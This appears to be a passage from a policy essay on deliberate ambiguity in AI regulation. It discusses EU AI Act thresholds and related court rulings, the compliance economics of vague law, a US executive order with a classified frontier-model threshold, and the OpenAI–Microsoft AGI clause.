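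The opposing argument rests on legal certainty, the principle that EU law must be clear enough for people to foresee its effects, particularly when they risk a penalty. A company can calculate when it passes 10^25 FLOP, but it may not know when its model matched the best rival model. However, the Court of Justice accepts general wording if a careful business could understand it with professional advice, so "high-impact capabilities" is not invalid merely because it is open-ended. A sensible compromise would be to require notification but not to fine a provider that had reasonable doubts about its model's capabilities.

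### Why guidelines bind the Commission but not the courts

In its guidelines, the Commission takes the narrower view of the duty to notify. The Court of Justice could reject that view, but the Commission would find it very hard to fine a provider that had relied on the guidelines for a model below 10^25 FLOP.

*Dansk Rørindustri v Commission*, a 2005 case about a cartel in heating pipes, involved guidelines the Commission had published on how it would calculate fines. The Court held that an institution which announces such rules limits its own discretion, and cannot depart from them in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. Departing without such reasons might also breach people's legitimate expectations. The Commission can still revise its guidelines for the future.

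This protection is weakest where the guidelines leave the most to the Commission's judgement. A developer whose language model used 9 × 10^22 FLOP can cite the guidelines' figure of 10^23, but the Commission reserved the right to treat exceptional models below that figure as general-purpose. The Commission would have to explain why this model was exceptional, which is easier than explaining a change of policy.

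The Commission's guidelines do not bind national courts. Suppose two companies dispute which of them had to prepare a modified model's documentation, and their contract gives the job to whoever is the "provider" under the AI Act. The judge could ignore the guidelines' one-third test or ask the Court of Justice what the Act means. The first authoritative ruling on the definitions could therefore come from a private lawsuit to which the Commission is not a party.

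### Challenges to designation

The closest European precedents concern online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission designates platforms one by one, using a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged its designation. It sells its own stock and hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform under the Act. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated from the outside sellers' share of sales that only about 30 million of them counted toward the threshold.

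The General Court, which hears such cases first, ruled against Zalando in September 2025. The test was whether people had been exposed to other sellers' information, even if they bought nothing. Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen such information from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. The court rejected Zalando's complaint about legal certainty even though the Commission had not used its power to adopt a binding method of counting.

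The same reasoning could matter a great deal for compute. Suppose a developer used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on a project and says that 4 × 10^24 of it went on failed experiments, which the Commission's method excludes. The model's total would then be 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. But if the developer's records don't separate the failed runs from the useful ones, the Commission could follow *Zalando* and count everything. A numerical threshold therefore favours companies that keep good records, and a developer near the threshold should separate its totals in advance.

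Amazon challenged the threshold itself rather than its user count, arguing among other things that online shops do not pose the systemic risks that justify the extra duties. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It left the legislature's threshold in place because it found no obvious error in the legislature's judgment that platforms of this size, including shops, could spread illegal products or content to a large part of the population.

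A developer that challenged the 10^25 FLOP threshold as arbitrary would probably lose for the same reason. The threshold covers some harmless models, but EU courts give legislators broad discretion in technical matters, and the AI Act lets the developer present evidence about its own model. The Digital Services Act has no equivalent procedure for a platform with more than 45 million users to argue that it is harmless.

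ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did have such a procedure but used it unsuccessfully. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company above certain thresholds for value and users is presumed to be a "gatekeeper", meaning a platform that other businesses depend on to reach customers. ByteDance argued that most of its market value came from China, that TikTok had no wider set of linked services, and that it was a newcomer challenging Facebook and Instagram. The General Court upheld the designation in July 2024. It noted that TikTok had quickly reached about half the size of each of those rivals, and that ByteDance had not provided enough evidence to cast serious doubt on the presumption.

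Companies can still rebut the presumption. In 2023 the Commission accepted arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should not be designated, although they exceeded the user thresholds. An AI developer might also have better evidence than ByteDance, which relied largely on the circumstances of its business. Test scores bear directly on whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

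The Commission's AI guidelines borrow their wording from the Digital Markets Act, which requires a company's arguments to "manifestly call into question" the presumption. In that Act, the phrase sets a first-stage test. If the arguments meet it, the Commission can open a full market investigation, and if they don't, it can reject them quickly. The AI Act omits the phrase and has no second stage. A developer could argue that the Commission is using a test for opening an investigation to decide the final outcome. This argument seems strong when the two Acts are read together, because the legislature had the older text available and left the phrase out.

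None of the three judgments may be final. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, and Zalando and Amazon both said that they would.

### The AI Office's first requests

Enforcement by the AI Office can now lead to disputes of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal from the market. It can also seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

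On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for being general-purpose and for having systemic risk. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about the upper tier's duties.

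The office had to classify providers to decide which would receive the longer version of the request. It may simply have relied on the providers' own notifications. No provider is publicly known to have contested its category in response, and no fine for misclassification has followed.

A provider that wrongly considers itself outside the upper tier now runs a greater risk than before August. Wilson Sonsini warns that failing to answer a request, or answering it inaccurately, can itself lead to a fine. A company may honestly misjudge whether its model matches the most advanced ones, but it has much less excuse for misreporting the compute or test scores behind that judgment.

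Many disagreements may never reach a judge. The AI Office's preferred first step is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which it expects to continue and perhaps intensify. These dialogues cost less than litigation and suit a regulator that is still learning. But the next provider with the same question can then rely only on the guidelines.

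## Does deliberate ambiguity help or harm oversight?

Lawmakers sometimes leave a definition unclear by accident and sometimes on purpose. Deliberate ambiguity may help them reach agreement, leave room for expert judgment, deter people from approaching a legal limit, or keep a test secret. Each aim calls for a different kind of ambiguity.

Legislators may pick vague words because they cannot agree on precise ones, as Joseph Grundfest and Adam Pritchard describe in *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders* (2002). Their main example is a 1995 American law that made it harder for shareholders to sue companies for fraud. It required shareholders to state facts giving rise to a "strong inference" that the company meant to deceive. Members of Congress who wanted a strict test and those who wanted a milder one could both claim that the phrase meant what they wanted. Federal appeals courts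 then read it in conflicting ways, and the Supreme Court did not settle its meaning until 2007. Ambiguity got the law passed, but people had to wait twelve years to learn what it required, which is longer than the Transformer, the design behind today's leading AI models, has existed.

A better reason for deliberate ambiguity is that it leaves room for expertise. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *The Value of Vagueness* that a vague law can serve its purpose better than a precise one. He gives the example of the English law against neglecting a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. Any fixed minimum age for leaving a child alone would be arbitrary, because the danger also depends on the child, the place and the length of time. One can defend the AI Act's reference to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" in the same way, since it lets officials adopt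 better tests of capability as researchers invent them.

Ambiguity can also deter companies from going near a legal limit, because they don't know exactly where it is. Nvidia could design its H20 chip to fall just below an American export threshold only because the government had published the number.

Finally, publishing a test can help people evade it. The US tax authority publishes tax rates but not the formula it uses to choose which returns to audit. Taxpayers know what they owe, but they can't predict whether they will be audited. Keeping a law's definition of scope secret goes further, because people then can't tell whether they have a duty at all.

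### What ambiguity costs

If a definition is unclear, two companies with equally capable models can reach opposite conclusions about whether the law covers them. The company that interprets the law more in its own favor then has an advantage over its more careful rival.

Ambiguity also gives officials more power. If two readings are defensible, an official can apply the strict one to a company the government dislikes and the lenient one to a company it favours, and the favouritism may be impossible to prove. American courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness, but that protects companies only in extreme cases.

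Small firms pay proportionately more for the uncertainty. If a thorough legal opinion costs €200,000, that is 2% of a year's revenue for a company that earns €10 million and 0.002% for one that earns €10 billion. The larger company probably also employs former officials who can guess how the agency will interpret the wording.

### Too much compliance or too little

John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) that unclear law can cause both under-compliance and over-compliance. A company that does too little may still escape liability, which weakens its reason to comply. But each extra precaution lowers the chance that a court will rule against it, which gives it a reason to do more than the law requires. Companies tend to be too cautious when the uncertainty is slight and not cautious enough when it is great.

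Their result concerns precautions, but it works much the same way for a compute threshold. Suppose that a developer would like to use 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, that each 10^24 FLOP is worth €1 million to it, and that being covered by the law would cost it €5 million. If the threshold is known to be 10^25, the developer stops there, because the remaining 3 × 10^24 FLOP would bring in €3 million and cost €5 million. Now suppose that it knows only a range, and that every value in the range is equally likely:

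| Where the threshold could be | Added chance of coverage per 10^24 FLOP | Expected cost per 10^24 FLOP | Compute the developer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10^25 | None until the threshold | €5 million, once | 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 50 points | €2.5 million | 9 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 10 points | €0.5 million | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The developer stops earlier than it would under a published threshold if the range is narrow, but if the range is wide, it trains the model it originally wanted and accepts an 80% chance of coverage. A government that relies on ambiguity to deter companies therefore has to keep the range narrow.

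The same logic applies to a company deciding whether to notify a regulator. Assume that notifying and its consequences cost €5 million, and that the regulator would catch and fine a covered company that stayed silent 20% of the time. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, as it is for model providers under the AI Act. If the company cares only about money and expects the maximum fine, it notifies when:

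chance of being covered × 0.2 × fine > €5 million

| Turnover | Maximum fine | Notifies if the chance of being covered is above |
|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €300 million | 5 / (0.2 × 300) ≈ 8% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 5 / (0.2 × 30) ≈ 83% |
| €100 million | €15 million | 5 / (0.2 × 15) ≈ 167%, so never |

Ambiguity affects the three companies differently. The largest notifies even when it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the law covers it, so the regulator receives some notices it does not need. The middle one would notify if it knew the law covered it, but not if a vague definition left it thinking the chance was 50%. A clearer definition would not lead the smallest to notify, because notifying would make financial sense for that company only if the regulator caught more than one in three silent companies.

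Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, which makes silence more attractive than it appears in the table. But they can also order a company to withdraw a model, and customers may avoid a company that broke the law, both of which make silence less attractive.

In this calculation, doubt about the law and doubt about enforcement are interchangeable. For the largest company, a 10% chance of being covered and a 20% chance of enforcement give a 2% chance of a fine, the same as certain coverage and a 2% chance of enforcement. In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman tested whether people treat such risks alike. In a series of survey experiments, they gave different groups different versions of a story in which somebody could gain from an act that might bring a penalty. Some versions left it unclear whether the law prohibited the act, while in others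 the law was clear but enforcement was uncertain.

Participants were more willing to go ahead when the doubt was about the law, even when the chance of a penalty was comparable. One explanation is that knowing an act is illegal makes people feel it is wrong, while an unclear law lets them tell themselves it is allowed. The experiments used hypothetical stories, and a large company has lawyers whose job is to resist such reasoning. Still, the finding suggests that a vague definition produces less compliance than expected penalties alone would predict.

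### A classified definition

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, went beyond vagueness. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

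Participation is voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. It may also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, which are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order never defines "covered frontier model". WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog, points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" either. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for answering. A developer that disagrees with a designation has little basis for a challenge because the record is classified.

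A secret threshold can be a rule for officials and a standard for everyone else. Suppose the classified test consists of 200 hacking tasks, and a model is covered if it completes at least 120. Officials can apply that test as mechanically as California applies its 10^26 threshold. A developer that has seen neither the tasks nor the pass mark has to guess whether the NSA will find its model dangerous enough, just as it would under an open-ended phrase. Officials set the test in advance, but the developer learns what it requires only when they decide whether the model is covered, and perhaps not even then.

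The developer is worse off in one way than under an ordinary standard, because only the company that receives a classified designation can learn from it. Once a court had ruled on Korobkin's unheated apartment, by contrast, every other landlord could read the decision.

A developer can learn roughly where the threshold is by asking repeatedly. Suppose that its own tests track the classified one closely, and that the threshold could be anywhere on a 100-point scale. If each model it submits falls in the middle of the remaining range, each yes or no cuts that range in half. After five answers it is:

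100 / 2^5 ≈ 3 points

Real models won't be so conveniently spaced, but a company that submits several a year will still learn far more than a start-up that submits one. Secrecy could therefore give the largest developers something close to a rule while their smaller competitors face a standard.

### Reasons for secrecy, and objections

The main reason for keeping a detailed test of hacking ability secret is that hackers could use it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* explains that attackers could use published benchmarks to evaluate or improve their own systems. Publication might also reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about, and it could let developers train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much safer.

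These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide which kinds of ability count, how long officials have to answer, or how a developer can appeal. The order classified only the benchmarking process and the threshold. Yet after finishing the voluntary framework that August, the White House kept it private as well. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

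The official also said that the administration was talking to many more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those three had already commented on a draft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that, according to a source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework on 4 August.

Five Democratic senators had written to the administration the day before, asking it to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. According to Campus Technology, their questions included how officials would identify models that pose a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether outside experts would take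 part, and how a developer could appeal.

The senators were reacting to a government order that they describe in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. The government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern that it did not disclose. It later described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models. The shutdown lasted nineteen days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions like this give customers a reason to switch to Chinese models.

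That order used export-control powers, not Executive Order 14409, but it makes the word "voluntary" less reassuring. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a covered frontier model is a strong candidate for export controls. So although a developer could in theory ignore a designation, it might worry about what the government would do next.

Objections have come from the right as well as the left. In September, 28 organisations, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might withhold some details for security, but wanted it to publish the framework's standards, structure and procedures. They also warned that sharing these only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could let the industry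 capture its regulator. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the selection of models was vague.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the definition fits its purpose. In *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren and Nguyen warn that if the definition is too narrow, dangerous models reach the public without evaluation, and if it is too broad, the reviews exhaust the few people qualified to do them. Nguyen adds that a model can look unremarkable in isolated testing but become a potent hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software.

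Two possible gaps are visible even without the threshold. Nolan reports that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, although some Chinese ones come close to the American frontier. The 30 days of access also come before release to trusted partners, so the order does not say when a company should offer a model it intends to keep for itself. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, O'Brien urges the NSA to consider such models explicitly, since companies often use their most capable systems internally long before release. The Hugging Face break-in, the month after the order, involved an unreleased model.

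### A public screen in front of classified tests

De Mooy proposes dividing the definition in two. The government would publish a screen based on compute or capability, so developers would know whether officials will review their model. Officials would then use classified tests to decide whether the model is dangerous. American export controls have worked like this for decades. The government publishes thresholds for exporters, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, but keeps its methods of assessment secret.

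A public screen would also need a cutoff, which brings back the problems of compute thresholds. A cutoff of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, while 10^25 would cover the sample model along with many models that pose little danger. The lower cutoff seems better, because the models it caught would only have to be tested. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25. If each review took the full 30 days, officials would have about two under way at any time, although that number will rise as training runs grow. De Mooy would add checks for dangerous changes made after training, since a compute threshold alone would miss them.

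A developer would know from the screen that a review was coming, but not how it would end. De Mooy therefore also wants a time limit after which the developer may release the model, a written explanation of any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority. Classification would protect technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place or what officials decided.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends adding assessors to the testing from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision. This would keep the threshold secret and make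 errors less likely, but developers still could not predict the result.

### What the government has disclosed

The most detailed public account of the definition comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, reports describe the framework as covering closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the August briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If so, part of the definition is vague even to the companies that have seen it, and developers can't predict their status because of this vagueness as well as the secrecy.

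Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The government responded that month with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework "very partly".

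Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It supplied an index that briefly describes each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft of an executive order. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

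The index does not reveal the threshold, but it lists messages about trusted partners beginning on 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. Officials therefore seem to have been treating at least one model as covered before they had finished writing the procedure. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, so officials must have classified at least some of it, although the order did not require them to.

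Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions as of 6 November. A judge could order the release of some pages, but courts rarely question a claim that disclosure would endanger national security. The threshold itself will probably stay secret unless the government publishes it.

### Systems that nobody could classify

Ambiguity can also affect many ordinary companies. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps businesses adopt AI, published a study of how a draft of the AI Act would classify 106 AI systems used in companies. The Act has a "high-risk" category for certain uses, such as hiring, separate from its tiers for general-purpose models. The study found that 18% of the systems were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% could not be clearly classified.

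The share of high-risk systems could therefore be from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. Even if every unclear system turned out to be low-risk, the share would exceed the Commission's estimate, so the Commission may also have underestimated the law's overall cost. However, appliedAI chose the systems itself, and they are not a random sample of European AI.

Little of this ambiguity seems to have been deliberate, and it did not obviously help anyone. By Kaplow's reasoning, if thousands of companies must apply a category to themselves, the legislature should do the work of defining it precisely. The final Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples, which moved some of that work to officials. The 40% figure applies to the draft, and clearer examples should reduce it.

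The frontier definitions raise the same difficulty for far fewer companies. If 40% of 30 models were hard to classify, a regulator could discuss all twelve with their developers, but it could not do that for 40% of the AI systems in Europe.

### The AGI clause

Private companies use deliberate ambiguity too. OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI described AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had achieved it.

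This is a very open standard. Somebody has to decide which work counts, how much is "most", and how autonomous "highly autonomous" is. The clause gave that decision to OpenAI, which had an enormous interest in the answer, since declaring AGI could have cut Microsoft off from its best technology. But the clause also let the companies make a deal while AGI seemed distant, without agreeing on what it was.

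As the technology improved and more money was at stake, the companies reduced the clause's importance. Journalists reported in late 2024 that an agreement from the previous year had added a financial test: whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This test was more precise, but it measured commercial success, and a system could be generally intelligent without being profitable.

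In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. In April 2026 they amended the agreement again so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, instead of depending on the ill-defined concept of AGI.

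The two companies could do this because they were the only parties and both wanted to keep working together. A developer covered by a vague statute cannot renegotiate it, and neither can the public the statute is meant to protect.

### When ambiguity has helped

Ambiguous wording has worked best where someone checks how people interpret it. The executives in the accounting experiments worried about such checks, while employers under New York City's Local Law 144 faced very few.

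Deliberate ambiguity has also worked better when people can find out what the law means before they act, as Chinese chatbot providers do by filing with the regulator. Executive Order 14409 also allows this, but it would serve smaller developers better if officials had to answer their questions by a deadline and publish a summary of each answer that omits the technical details.

No public evidence yet shows whether the secret threshold has made anyone safer. Officials may have used it to find a dangerous model and fix software before attackers could exploit it, but that would probably be classified too.

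Deliberate ambiguity is hardest to judge when it results from compromise, because the alternative to a vague law may be no law. A vague phrase is worth accepting if the rest of the statute is valuable and someone has the power to clarify the phrase soon. Congress could have limited the confusion over "strong inference" by telling an agency to define it within a year. An AI law can include the same instruction and set a provisional compute threshold that applies until the agency acts, as Executive Order 14110 did in 2023.
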